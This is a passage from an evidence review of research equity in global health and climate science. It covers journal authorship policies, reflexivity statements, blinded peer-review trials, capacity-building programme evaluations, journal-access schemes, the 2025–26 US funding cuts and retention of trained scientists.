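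No one appears to have regularly surveyed officials in the same Southern countries about their trust in the IPCC, so there is no direct record of whether that trust rose. Indirect signs are ambiguous. Many more governments belong to the Panel than in 1988, but many seldom attend. Governments with more at stake in the climate negotiations have stronger reasons to attend and to nominate authors, whether or not they trust the science. The evidence for warming also became much stronger over the same period, which could have raised trust without any change in authorship. Trust could also be a cause of wider authorship rather than a result, because a government that already respects the IPCC will put more effort into finding authors for it.

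A survey experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show officials the same IPCC finding, tell a randomly chosen group that scientists from their country had helped to write it, and compare how much each group relied on it. This would measure the effect of knowing that those scientists took part, but not the effect of what they tell their ministries when they return home, which may matter more.

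The recent dispute over AR7's timetable suggests that record participation has not ended suspicion. CarbonCopy reported that India, China, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and South Africa resisted a faster schedule, partly because it would make participation harder for developing countries. India argued that "haste leads to shoddy work". Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who attended the February 2025 session in China, said that in governments with small teams, the same experts often both write and review the reports. Some of these governments may also have other reasons to prefer a later report. Saudi Arabia, for instance, exports oil and has little to gain from stronger evidence reaching the 2028 stocktake on time.

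Views within the global South also differed. Youba Sokona, a Malian scientist and former IPCC vice-chair, wrote a letter urging a faster timetable. Merner said small island states wanted both inclusion and speed.

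## Tests of journal policies against extractive research

Journals publish most of the studies that a global assessment can cite, and their authorship rules affect who gets credit for them. Since about 2020, a number of health journals have used these rules to discourage parachute research, which left about one in seven papers on sub-Saharan Africa without a local author. Some journals refuse papers that leave out local scientists, while others only ask authors to explain the omission. Evidence on the effects of these policies comes mainly from one journal's before-and-after comparison and several experiments on how reviewers and readers judge research.

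### Refusals, questionnaires and codes

The strictest rules concern the author list. *PLOS Medicine* now requires local researchers to be first or last authors of papers from global research, according to its editors Odeny and Bosurgi (2022) in *Time to end parachute science*. The cancer journal *ecancermedicalscience* announced in 2020 that it would accept only papers that had an author from a low- or middle-income country or mattered significantly to under-resourced settings, according to *Authorship of Publications Supported by NCI-Funded Grants Involving Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. *Health Policy and Planning* instead set a journal-wide target for at least half of its articles to have a first or senior author from a low- or middle-income country.

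The best-known rule is looser. The Lancet's editors said in 2022 that they would keep rejecting papers with data from Africa that "fail to acknowledge African collaborators". Taken literally, this rule would allow a paper that only thanks those collaborators in a line at the end.

Other publishers ask for information without setting a minimum. Since 2021, editors at PLOS, a non-profit publisher, have been able to send a questionnaire to authors who did research in another country or community. Authors without a local colleague on the paper must explain why there is none. Editors and reviewers see the answers, and PLOS publishes them with the article. eLife adapted the form and may also request it for studies that use samples from abroad or concern Indigenous lands. It publishes the completed form only if the authors turn their reviewed preprint into a final version. Cell Press made its questionnaire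 optional, according to *Equity in global health research* (Saleh, Masekela and colleagues, 2022).

Codes of conduct cover the whole study, from the choice of question onwards. San communities in South Africa published one in 2017, asking researchers for respect, honesty, fairness and care and expecting them to follow the San's own approval process. In 2018, a European project produced the TRUST code for research in poorer settings, and the European Commission applies it to research it funds. The Cape Town Statement, which grew out of a 2022 conference on research integrity, addresses universities and funders as well as journals. *Bridging Research Integrity and Global Epidemiology* (2020) provides guidelines for epidemiologists, which 45 experts commented on in the first round of consultation. Their agreement suggests the advice is sensible, but nobody appears to have measured whether any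 of these codes changed who leads studies or benefits from them. A code attached to a grant has one clear advantage over a journal's rule, because it applies before the research begins.

### Reflexivity statements

A reflexivity statement is authors' published declaration of how their research partnership shared decisions, credit and benefits. The editors of *Anaesthesia* began work on a standard version after receiving several papers they suspected were parachute research. The resulting list of 15 questions appeared in 2021 in *Consensus statement on measures to promote equitable authorship*, by Morton, Vercueil and colleagues. Authors explain, for example, how the study addresses local priorities, how they used funding to support the local team, and who had access to the data. Editors get a shorter checklist, which includes whether a partner from the poorer country is first or last author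 and, if not, why.

Morton and colleagues wanted editors to judge each paper individually because affiliations can mislead. Someone writing about the health effects of a war may need a post abroad if the dictator who waged it is still in power. Taylor, Heinz and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship reflexivity statements*, add that naming a local researcher on a study of drug users or undocumented migrants can expose them to legal or social harm. They argue that that researcher should decide whether to take the risk.

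One published statement accompanies *Exploring the use of solid fuels for cooking and household air pollution*, a study of poor urban settlements in Malawi and Kenya. The British, Kenyan and Malawian researchers state that they designed the study and applied for its funding together. They also state that local institutions employed two research assistants full time and trained them in analysis and academic writing, and that one of the assistants helped to write the paper. These claims are specific enough for a colleague to dispute. But the editors ask in their checklist where the first and last authors work, and the statement gives their sex and career stages instead. The team also wrote the statement itself, and a junior partner who felt excluded would have little reason to say so in print.

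By January 2024, six journals had adopted the statement, including *BMJ Global Health* and *The Lancet Global Health*. Taylor and colleagues were then interviewing authors to find out whether completing it had changed anything or become a box-ticking exercise. No finished evaluation seems to have appeared since. In September 2026, *Advancing Equity for Global Health Author Teams within the Publishing Ecosystem* still called for evidence that such measures increase equity.

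A reasonable test would be easy to run because the journals adopted the statement at different times. Researchers could compare changes in local first authorship at each journal with changes at similar journals that had not yet adopted it. This would separate the effect of the statement from the general trend, but it would not show whether partnerships had become fairer.

### A before-and-after comparison at one journal

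The fullest evaluation of a journal's policy comes from *Global Health: Science and Practice*, published at Johns Hopkins University. Between September 2020 and March 2021, its editors began encouraging researchers who submitted papers about a particular country to include an author from that country or justify not doing so. They also made it standard to have at least one reviewer from the country, and recruited an editor based in India.

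Ricca, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *Toward decolonizing knowledge production in global public health*, compared papers from 2018–2020 with papers from 2021–2022. They report that the share of authors working in low- and middle-income countries rose from 40 to 55 per cent, and the share of first authors working there rose from 18 to 45 per cent. The share of articles with at least one author working there rose from 70 to 94 per cent. The trend is less clear in their yearly figures.

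| Share from low- and middle-income countries | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 39.7% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| First authors | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% | 45.4% |
| Articles with any such author | 70.3% | 56.1% | 75.0% | 93.8% |

The headline numbers match 2019 alone and 2022 alone, although Ricca and colleagues present them as results for the two periods. Using a simple average of the years in each period, the rise in first authors is about 22 percentage points instead of 28. All three measures fell in 2020, before the policy could have had any effect, so part of the increase in 2021 may have been a recovery from an unusually poor year.

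Even so, the rise was large. Dimitris and colleagues found that the share of papers about low-income countries with a first author from such a country grew by less than half a percentage point a year up to 2017. A general trend at that pace would explain very little of the rise.

The pandemic could explain more. The journal received many extra papers about COVID-19, and travel restrictions may have left more of the work to local teams. The evaluation had no comparison journal that could show how much authorship changed elsewhere. But the increase outlasted the pandemic. Abraham, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Community Over Commercialization*, report that by September 2024 authors from poorer countries made up 63 per cent of the total and 47 per cent of first authors. The share of articles with any such author was 90 per cent. (They give its starting point as 61 per cent, not 70.)

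The editors changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered, but acceptance rates provide a clue. Papers with a first author from a poorer country had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance both before and after the changes, while the rate for those with one from a rich country fell from 21 to 17 per cent. If the mix of submissions had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the share of first authors from poorer countries by only about three percentage points. Most of the increase must therefore have come from a change in who was first author on submitted papers.

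That could mean that more local scientists were leading research and choosing this journal, or that foreign teams had moved a local colleague to the front of the author list. The counts would look the same either way. All five evaluators, who edited or advised the journal, acknowledge that they may have encouraged tokenism.

The most direct measure of whether the policy worked is the number of papers about a country that have no author from that country. Only six such papers appeared after the change, or 3 per cent of the total. Ricca and colleagues do not give the figure for earlier years, so it is unclear how far the number fell.

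### Articles about the whole world

Rules on including an author from the country studied have no effect on articles about global health in general. Most of the recent papers in *Global Health: Science and Practice* without an author from a poorer country were general articles like these. Global assessments are also general in scope, which limits how much such rules could directly change who writes them.

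In *Towards inclusive authorship*, Longley and Bandara (2025) examined the 136 opinion pieces, reviews and essays that editors at PLOS Global Public Health had commissioned or invited by the end of 2024. The journal was founded in 2021 to make the field more inclusive. Of the 878 authors, 609 (69 per cent) worked in high-income countries, as did 76 per cent of first authors. On average, scientists in low- and middle-income countries made up 43 per cent of an article's authors when it was about such countries, but 25 per cent when it was on a global topic. More than half of the articles were on global topics.

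This is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether the journal was improving or how it compared with others. It also provides little evidence about PLOS's questionnaire, which covers research done in other communities, not opinion pieces. But the editors had more control over these articles than over any others, and they had publicly committed to avoiding "the same Global North voices". The most likely explanation is that editors invite people they know or whose names they recognise, as can also happen when IPCC selectors look for chapter leaders.

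### Whether readers mark down research from poor countries

The gap in acceptance rates could reflect prejudice, but research teams in poorer countries may also have had smaller budgets or less help with writing. To separate these explanations, researchers have changed the apparent origin of a text and left everything else the same.

In 2017, Matthew Harris and colleagues at Imperial College London tested whether the stated origin of research affects how clinicians in England rate it. They attributed four published abstracts to Harvard, Freiburg, Addis Ababa or Mzuzu in Malawi. The clinicians, who thought the study was about speed-reading, rated each abstract twice, about a month apart, with the origin switched between a rich and a poor country. Of the 551 who completed the first round, 347 completed both, and only three noticed the switch.

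Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, give the results on a scale from 0 to 100. A rich-country label raised the score for relevance by 4.5 points, for likelihood of recommending the abstract to a colleague by 3.1, and for strength of evidence by 1.4, though the last difference could be due to chance. Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, described the first two effects as around 25 per cent, which would be correct only if the average scores were below 20.

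The trial shows that the label mattered, but not that the clinicians were prejudiced about quality. A doctor in Leeds might reasonably expect a study from Malawi to be less relevant to her patients. The effect was small and uncertain on the question that dealt most directly with quality. The participants were also ordinary readers with no power to reject a paper.

A larger experiment found even less evidence of bias. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate one abstract each for originality, credibility, significance and clarity. The abstract was labelled as coming from a prestigious American university, a less prestigious one, or a less prestigious university abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, any average difference due to the label was probably smaller than 0.3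 points. Public health researchers were less interested in opening the full paper when the university was abroad, but with 36 comparisons, one or two such results would be likely by chance. The foreign universities were in countries with lower scientific standing, but not necessarily low incomes, so the result applies only loosely to a university like Mzuzu's.

Nielsen and colleagues point out that bias could be stronger when reviewers have something at stake. It could also operate before anyone reads the abstract, or when scientists decide whom to cite.

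### Hiding authors' names

In 2019, *Functional Ecology*, a journal of the British Ecological Society, began a three-year trial on real submissions. It randomly chose whether reviewers could see who had written each paper, and more than 100 associate editors handled the papers. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reports that papers whose first author lived in a country with high human development or high English proficiency did much better than other papers when reviewers knew the authors' identities, but about equally well when they did not.

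This is the strongest evidence that bias by country affects publication, and that a journal can reduce it. The journal assigned papers at random, so differences in quality cannot explain why the gap appeared only when names were visible. Anonymity also lowered ratings on average, which suggests that it worked mainly by removing an advantage for authors from richer countries. The trial did not track which findings held up. If a laboratory's reputation is a useful guide to its reliability, reviewers lose some information when names are hidden.

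Making anonymity optional would probably not help much, because authors from rich and English-speaking countries are the least likely to choose it. Editors can also still see the names if they are hidden only from reviewers. *Editors Are Biased Too* (2024) reanalysed the trial's data and found that editors tended to favour high-scoring papers whose first author was a man from a very highly developed country. It recommends hiding names from editors as well. Editors influence a paper's fate by deciding whether to send it out for review and whom to ask.

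Reviewers' biases may differ between fields. Skopec and colleagues report that, at a computer science conference, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers from leading universities but showed no clear preference for American ones. Anonymity is also harder to maintain in global health, because a paper on malaria in Malawi has to say where the patients were, and reviewers may guess from that who wrote it.

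Anonymous review also conflicts with reflexivity statements. A reviewer can't assess whether Malawian partners led a study without learning that the authors include Malawians. A journal could solve this by having a staff member check the statement and giving reviewers only the anonymous paper. No journal appears to have tested this combination.

### Token authors, paperwork and fees

Stricter rules requiring local authors increase the temptation to add a name just to comply. A scientist who becomes first author of a study she did not design gains a publication, but she may learn little and will have to answer for any errors. *Advancing Equity for Global Health Author Teams within the Publishing Ecosystem* warns that this can harm junior researchers as much as exclusion does. But a rule may also give a local scientist the standing to ask for real work on the analysis. It is unknown which happens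 more often, but researchers could study this by interviewing local first authors in confidence.

Some remedies make it easier for researchers to make real contributions. In November 2022, more than 50 members of an HIV research collaboration between Switzerland and six southern African countries discussed unequal authorship. *Authorship inequalities in global health research* reports that they favoured joint first and last authorship and a generous reading of the usual criteria, so that collecting data could count if the person also helped revise the paper. They noted that colleagues in low-income countries often have no academic post and no time for research. Paid research time would address that shortage of time, but a journal's form cannot.

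Answering fifteen questions is also a burden for a small team, though a minor task for a large project with administrators. Morton and colleagues accept that projects with little funding may be unable to answer them all. Authors fill in the form when they submit a paper, long after they have chosen the research question and spent the money, so the author list is one of the few things they can still change. Taylor and colleagues want teams to discuss the questions while planning a study and funders to consider them when awarding grants. Those seem better times to raise them, because a funder can still refuse to pay for a badly designed partnership.

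Publication fees can undo what an authorship rule achieves. *Global Health: Science and Practice* charged neither authors nor readers and helped inexperienced authors with their writing, because the US Agency for International Development paid most of its costs. That support ended in February 2025. By August the journal was working through its backlog and delaying new submissions, while its publisher looked for funding so it would not have to charge authors.

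Many commercial publishers offer fee waivers instead. According to Longley and Bandara, Springer Nature's waiver covers more than 70 low- and lower-middle-income countries, so it excludes upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil. Universities in rich countries often have agreements with publishers that cover the fee, but some apply only if the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and answers readers' questions, works at one of those universities. A team with a Ugandan leader and a British partner then has a financial reason to give that role to the British partner, even at a journal that asks for local leadership.

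## Evaluations of research training and capacity-building programmes

A journal can require a local first author, but local researchers need training to fill that role. Capacity building is the training, funding and institutional support meant to enable a country to do and judge research on its own. Two of the African health programmes described below cost $230 million together. Evaluations show that many of the people supported by such programmes finished degrees and published papers, but they rarely show what those people would have done without the support. The most careful comparisons concern a simpler kind of help, free access to journals.

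### Individuals, institutions and national systems

A programme may aim to train individuals, strengthen institutions or build a national research system. Individual training has worked if former trainees lead studies, win grants and hold research posts. An institution is stronger if it can teach its own doctoral students, manage grants and keep research going when a senior professor leaves. A national system also needs local money for research and officials who use the results. If a college trains 20 researchers and the ministry then posts them all to hospitals elsewhere, the programme has helped the researchers without strengthening the college.

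*Fostering Sustainable Biomedical Research Training in Mozambique* is unusual in measuring two of these levels separately. The evaluators counted papers and conference talks for individuals, and new postgraduate programmes, degrees and courses for the university. But they compared the papers trainees had published before joining with those the grant later supported. People at the start of a research career have usually published little, so the number was almost bound to rise.

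At the national level it is harder to link a change to any one programme. *The evolution of health policy and systems research* examined such research in 11 low- and middle-income countries and the role of an international body that promotes it there. The number of papers grew by an average of 34 per cent a year from 1999 to 2020, compared with about 3 per cent for science as a whole. Compounded over 21 years, growth of 34 per cent would multiply output more than 400 times, so the average probably reflects large percentage jumps in the early years, when there were few papers. Brazil, South Africa and India published the most, and all three had substantial research systems of their own.

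### Doctoral training at African universities

Nine universities and four research institutes in Africa, with partners elsewhere, started the Consortium for Advanced Research Training in Africa (CARTA) in 2008. It supports doctoral students in public health, many of whom keep teaching while they study. Every fellow attends four residential seminars at African universities.

*Gender responsive multidisciplinary doctoral training program* reports that 67 per cent of the fellows in CARTA's first four yearly intakes had graduated by the end of 2018, but only 34 per cent had done so within the expected 4.3 years. It calls that rate relatively impressive given the fellows' teaching duties. This may be true, but checking it would require comparing the fellows with other lecturers studying for doctorates at the same universities. According to *Resilience of research capacity strengthening initiatives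 in Africa during crises*, CARTA had supported 245 fellows by 2020, of whom 97 had graduated, and graduates had taken up 72 postdoctoral places.

Even the number of papers by CARTA fellows is uncertain. One evaluation counted 651 articles up to the end of 2018, while Uwizeye, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing collaborative research output between early-career health researchers in Africa*, analysed 806 from the same years. Incomplete reporting may explain some of the difference. *CARTA fellows’ scientific contribution to the African public and population Health Research* acknowledges that it relied on fellows to report their own papers and had no information on whether the work influenced policy.

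Fellows had also won more than $9 million in research grants on top of their CARTA awards. This is better evidence of ability than a paper count, because other funders had judged their proposals. Some fellows might have won grants without CARTA's training, since CARTA chose them for their promise.

### Grants to medical schools and research consortia

The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI) gave $130 million to 13 medical schools in 12 African countries between 2010 and 2015. The money came from the US government's HIV programme and the US National Institutes of Health, and investigators at the African schools ran the projects. Eduardo Mondlane University in Mozambique, for example, received $10.62 million. According to *The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI), a collaborative paradigm*, the university formed a consortium with two new universities in underserved parts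 of the country.

*The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI)* reports that the African investigators extended the work to more than 60 medical schools. It credits the programme with stimulating ten new schools, a doubling of students at some schools and a tripling of postgraduates at others. Since the aim was to strengthen institutions, these results are more relevant than a list of papers would be. However, the original 13 schools had competed for their grants, so they may have been the best placed to expand. Schools that narrowly missed a grant would have made a useful comparison.

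Programme staff and funders wrote much of the published assessment. Glass, Katz and colleagues (2018) call MEPI "audacious" in *What has the MEPI Program Taught Us?*. All four worked at the Fogarty International Center, the part of the NIH that supports research training abroad. They knew the programme well, but they were judging their own institution's work.

Grant holders have similar incentives. *Achieving a robust mentoring and research capacity program in a LMIC*, an evaluation of a training scheme for Nigerian academics, reports a high return on investment "in keeping with expectations from the funders". It adds that good publications show the money was well spent and are "an invitation for bigger grants".

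DELTAS Africa, which Wellcome and the British government fund, supports African-led consortia of institutions. Its first phase, from 2015 to 2021, cost $100 million and paid for 11 consortia. *DELTAS Africa Factsheet 2023* (Science for Africa Foundation, 2023) reports that they trained or mentored 2,011 people, from undergraduates to senior researchers. STINT (2026), a Swedish foundation for research cooperation, gives a lower figure of just over 1,167 fellows by 2025, presumably because it leaves out people who received less support.

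Dividing the cost by the larger number gives about $50,000 a person, but this is a poor measure of value for money. The grants also paid for research and laboratories, and the count treats undergraduates and doctoral students as equal.

*Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative* took another approach to DELTAS, using earlier studies and interviews with the programme's designers to work out how support was meant to strengthen universities, and under what conditions. Later evaluators can use this to decide what to look for, but the designers' explanation of how the programme should work is not evidence that it worked that way.

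### More papers, but few more first authors

A Fogarty programme at a government medical college in India shows how a paper count can mislead. *Impact of the Fogarty Training Program on Trainee and Institutional Research Capacity* followed 21 teaching staff. They contributed to 18 papers in the five years before the programme and 49 in the five years to April 2019.

Papers with a trainee as first author rose only from 8 to 11, and their share of the total fell from 44 to 22 per cent. Trainees took part in much more research but led only slightly more of it. They could have become co-authors through joint projects with outside partners whether or not their skills had improved.

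Other results are more encouraging. Thirteen of the 21 had started studies of their own design, and six had completed them. Seventeen still worked at the college. The evaluators did not compare them with untrained colleagues, who may also have published more as they became more senior.

Programmes count papers partly because employers and funders do. *HIV Research Training Partnership of the University of Zambia and Vanderbilt University* describes a programme that used CareerTrac, the NIH's system for tracking former trainees' publications, presentations and grants. These records would not show whether a health ministry had changed a treatment guideline because of a trainee's study.

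### Climate grants and selection for AR7

Fourteen of the experts chosen for AR7 have grants from the Degrees Initiative, which funds scientists in low- and middle-income countries to study solar radiation modification (proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight). Eight are lead authors, five are review editors and one is a coordinating lead author, according to the Degrees Initiative's *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025).

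Most of the 14 researchers would probably have reached these positions without the grants. Two were already vice-chairs of Working Group I, and Govindasamy Bala of the Indian Institute of Science was joining his third IPCC assessment. The initiative itself says its researchers came from established fields and added this subject to their work. None of the 14 works in a low-income country, and three are at the University of Cape Town.

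The grants may still have influenced what these authors know. Degrees says it lets researchers choose their own questions, but the questions have to be about solar radiation modification. Four of the 14 will work on the same Working Group I chapter, which covers ways of stabilising temperature. A single funder could therefore affect which subjects Southern authors know best, even if it doesn't affect how many are selected.

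To find out whether such grants help people become IPCC authors, a funder could compare successful applicants with those it narrowly rejected. If it had more good candidates than places, it could choose by lottery among those closest to the cutoff. The IPCC's heavily oversubscribed chapter scientist scheme would have been well suited to this.

### Whether free journals raise output

Research4Life gives institutions in poorer countries free or cheap access to journals. According to WHO (2026), it began as a three-year pilot in 2001, and by 2023 it served more than 11,000 institutions. Its programmes include Hinari for health and OARE for environmental science. Hinari is free for institutions in the poorest countries and costs $1,500 a year for those in somewhat richer ones.

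Research4Life's *Research Output in Developing Countries Reveals 194% Increase in Five Years* (2009) reported a "194% or 6.4-fold increase" in published articles. The two figures are inconsistent, because a rise of 194 per cent is slightly less than a tripling. Data in *Sharing Science* suggest that the roughly sixfold increase was in the growth rate, not in the number of articles. In countries eligible for low-price access, output grew by 30 per cent from 1996 to 2002 and by 194 per cent from 2002 to 2008. Output in countries with free access grew by 145 per cent, less than in those that had to pay.

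Philip Davis noted in The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) that output had grown by 293 per cent in Brazil and 263 per cent in South Korea, neither of which was eligible. Developing countries had also doubled their research spending between 2002 and 2007. Andrew Plume, the Elsevier analyst who produced the figures, replied that he had never aimed to prove cause and effect. He added that output in four eligible countries had turned upwards around 2002, when Hinari began, while Brazil and South Korea had grown steadily throughout. The timing is better evidence than the totals, but research takes years to plan and publish, so an immediate upturn more likely had other causes.

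Later studies compared institutions instead of countries:

| Scheme | Institutions studied | Effect on number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| TEEAL (agriculture) | 70 in 11 African countries | No apparent increase |
| OARE (environment) | 2,490 in Kenya, Nigeria, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru | About 30% more, with a range of 19 to 41% |
| Hinari (health) | Institutions in 99 countries | About 0.75 more per institution each quarter |

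The TEEAL result comes from Davis's own abstract, which Garfield (2011) reproduced in *Various papers of interest to SIG Metrics readers*. Papers from institutions with access to TEEAL cited 2.6 more works on average, but only 0.4 of these were in journals from the collection.

The OARE and Hinari studies used a more demanding method, triple differences. Suppose a university joins OARE, and its yearly output then rises from 10 to 16 papers in environmental science and from 10 to 12 in other fields. Its environmental papers have risen by four more than its other papers. If that difference is only one paper at universities that did not join, the estimated effect of OARE is three papers a year. The method removes the effect of a good new vice-chancellor, who would help every department, and of a worldwide boom in environmental research.

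A 2018 draft of *Does Online Access Promote Research in Developing Countries?*, by Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck, estimated that OARE increased publications by 48 to 57 per cent. The published version (2020) puts the increase at 29.6 per cent, or about two extra papers for an institution that published seven over the whole period. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how researchers estimate it. The least productive institutions barely gained, and only about 5 per cent of eligible institutions had joined by 2012.

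*Access to science and innovation in the developing world* (Cuntz, Mueller-Langer and colleagues, 2024) found increases in papers and clinical trials at institutions that joined Hinari, but no increase in how often patents cited their research. The result for trials may be slightly too high, because these institutions seem to have been improving already. Health grants might also explain the extra papers, because if institutions tended to join Hinari when they won large HIV grants, their health research would have grown faster than their other work even without the journals. Three of the study's five authors also worked at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs another Research4Life programme.

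Cuntz and Muscarnera (2024), in an article for WIPO, described the effect as an increase of up to 75 per cent. This appears to be a misreading, because the study measures output as a number of papers, so its estimate of 0.754 means an extra three-quarters of a paper per quarter. The percentage increase depends on how much an institution published before.

With Hinari, the least productive institutions gained 0.40 papers a quarter and the most productive gained 0.62, so Cuntz and colleagues concluded that the programme widens the gap between them. The gap does widen in numbers of papers, but 0.40 papers a quarter could be a larger proportional gain for an institution that had published in fewer than 20 quarters over almost three decades.

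Free access probably increases output where researchers already have the time and money to use it. It may also help assessments directly, because authors who can read the literature can judge it better, even if they publish no more research.

### Long funding, local control and research posts

The programmes with the most substantial reported results were usually long and usually led by African institutions. Only a third of CARTA's early fellows finished within 4.3 years, so a typical five-year grant would have ended before many graduated. In Mozambique, evaluators were still counting papers from MEPI and its successor in 2022, 12 years after MEPI began.

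Local control probably helped MEPI to spread, because its African investigators built the partnerships that took it beyond the original schools. DELTAS also relies on African-led consortia. But this evidence comes from programmes that describe themselves as successful, and nobody has compared them with foreign-run programmes of the same length and cost.

Training also achieves little if there is no research post afterwards. Nobes (2023), in *Listening to the voices of early-career researchers in the Global South*, reports a survey of 7,972 people, 70 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Of the respondents, 86 per cent lacked enough funding, 90 per cent said the available support was not enough for them to progress, and just under half felt secure in their jobs. Most belonged to a network that offers free help with publishing, so people who needed help may be over-represented. The Indian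 college avoided part of this problem by training staff who already had permanent employers, which may be one reason most of them stayed.

### The US cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and ended 80 per cent of its global health awards, according to Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026). Public Citizen is an advocacy group that opposes the policy, and the 80 per cent is a share of awards, not of dollars. Many of the awards paid for health services, not research or training.

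The losses also reached American institutions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received half of its malaria control money through USAID. Christopher Braden, who runs the centre responsible, told a conference in November 2026 that the agency could no longer keep its division of parasitic diseases and malaria. Matthew Davis (2026) reports in *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities* that the agency moved some of the work elsewhere and kept a core malaria group, but lost many of its experts. Even strong institutions in rich countries can therefore depend too heavily on one source of money.

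In January 2025, the US government began halting grants in South Africa, including those from the NIH. Many clinical trials stopped and many researchers lost their jobs (Human, 2026, *World’s largest biomedical research funder lifts ban on South Africa*). The NIH lifted its ban on funding research in the country in August 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *NIH Lifts Ban On Research In South Africa*). According to allAfrica's *World’s Largest Research Funder Ends Ban on South Africa* (2026), an internal memo justified the change by distinguishing NIH grants from foreign aid. South African researchers welcomed the decision but warned that the freeze had already disrupted major HIV and TB programmes.

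South Africa had more research capacity than most countries these programmes serve. Its scientists could run large trials but could not quickly replace the NIH's money. A programme can therefore train individuals successfully, and even build good laboratories, while leaving a national system dependent on decisions made in Washington. This is not evidence that earlier training failed, because a sudden order to stop would damage a university anywhere.

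DELTAS had different donors. In its second phase it supported 14 consortia and 75 institutions in 36 countries. But that phase was due to end in 2026, and the institutions still depend largely on two British sources of funding. Research4Life has a similar weakness because it relies on publishers' goodwill. In 2011 several publishers withdrew Hinari access from Bangladesh and restored it only after protests, according to *On the Path to Global Open Access* (2011). The partners have since promised to continue until 2030, but Research4Life's 2023 announcement gives no commitment beyond that date.

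Having several donors would reduce these risks, as would contracts that guarantee enough money to close a project in an orderly way. Local research budgets would do more, though they can be cut too. Evaluators could now compare how many staff and projects institutions kept if they relied mainly on the NIH with how many similar institutions kept if they had several funders. Lifting the ban lets South African teams apply for new grants, but some of the people they laid off will have found other work or moved abroad.

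## Career tracking and natural experiments on whether trained scientists stay

The South African researchers who lost their jobs in 2025 could look for another research post at home, move abroad or leave research. Retention is the share of trained scientists who still work in their home country after a given time, though some studies count only those who still do research. The IPCC may still count a Kenyan scientist who emigrates as a Kenyan author, because it counts by citizenship, but she no longer teaches students or supervises research in Kenya.

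### How the method of counting changes the rate

TDR, a tropical disease research programme based at WHO, has run a fellowship since 1999 that places researchers and doctors from poorer countries with drug companies or research organisations for about a year. *From fellows to leaders* (Vahedi, Assefa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of former fellows, half of whom had finished at least seven years earlier. Of the 128 people on TDR's list, two had died, ten had email addresses that no longer worked, and 28 did not answer. Of the 88 who replied, 62 lived in their country of citizenship.

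| Method of counting | Fellows | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in their country of citizenship | 62 of 88 | 70% |
| Respondents anywhere outside high-income countries | 69 of 88 | 78% |
| All living fellows, if everyone missing had left home | 62 of 126 | 49% |
| All living fellows, if everyone missing had stayed | 100 of 126 | 79% |

Leaving out people who cannot be traced, as is usual, gives a retention rate of 70 per cent, but the true figure could be from 49 to 79. Counting a move to another poorer country as staying adds eight points. That definition may suit a funder that wants to strengthen African science as a whole, but not a ministry that has lost its only trial statistician. Most of the 19 respondents in high-income countries were there for doctorates or research fellowships, so some may go home.

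Career-tracking studies vary widely in how completely they trace graduates. *Early career retention of Malawian medical graduates* found at least partial information on all 256 people it followed, in 18 cases by asking third parties. *An exploratory study on transformational leadership competencies in global health* (2026) had an estimated response rate of 11.5 per cent among PhD graduates of three networks, and a fifth of the email addresses at one network failed.

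### Training at home and abroad

The table compares the WHO fellowship with other groups. It draws on *Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023), *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012), *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, *From medical school to global health leadership* and *Lessons learned from regional training of paediatric nephrology fellows in Africa*.

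| Group | Place of training | Follow-up | In home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO fellows | About a year abroad | 88 of 128, median 7 years later | 70% of respondents |
| African HIV researchers | Mainly the United States | 426, through publications | 57% published from home |
| Fulbright science PhDs, with a duty to return | United States | 244 with traceable careers, to 2007 | 77% at some point |
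| Similar PhDs without that duty | United States | 244 with traceable careers, to 2007 | 36% at some point |
| Ugandan field epidemiologists, first five cohorts | Uganda | 47 of 49 | 86% |
| Zimbabwean field epidemiologists, first five cohorts | Zimbabwe | All 26 | 42% |
| Aga Khan University medical graduates, 1988–2019 | Pakistan | 55% response | 18% of respondents |
| African specialists in children's kidney disease | Elsewhere in Africa | All 27 | 93% |

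Training people at home does not ensure that they stay. Of the Aga Khan graduates who responded, 71 per cent lived in the United States. They are doctors, whose skills transfer abroad more easily than knowledge of Pakistani field sites. Uganda and Zimbabwe ran the same kind of programme, yet Uganda kept twice the share of its early graduates. Four of the 26 Zimbabweans had died, and half of the rest were abroad. The most likely reason for the difference is Zimbabwe's economic collapse after 2000, so conditions at home may matter more than where the training took place. Nearly all the later graduates in both countries had stayed, but they had had less time to leave.

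The kidney specialists trained within Africa, and all went home for at least two years. The WHO fellowship is closest to a split programme, because fellows spend a year abroad and TDR expects them to return to their institutions. But these groups differ in profession, decade and method of selection, so the table cannot show how the types of training rank. *RCT Ideas for Science in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Lyons, 2025) lists questions that researchers still need to test, including how graduate study abroad, rather than at home, affects science in the student's home country.

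### Colleagues of African HIV researchers who came home

Since 1988 the Fogarty International Center has paid American universities to train African HIV researchers, many of them to master's or doctoral level. Fry and Ganguli followed 2,519 scientists who had published on HIV, malaria or related diseases and were already working at the institutions that returning trainees joined.

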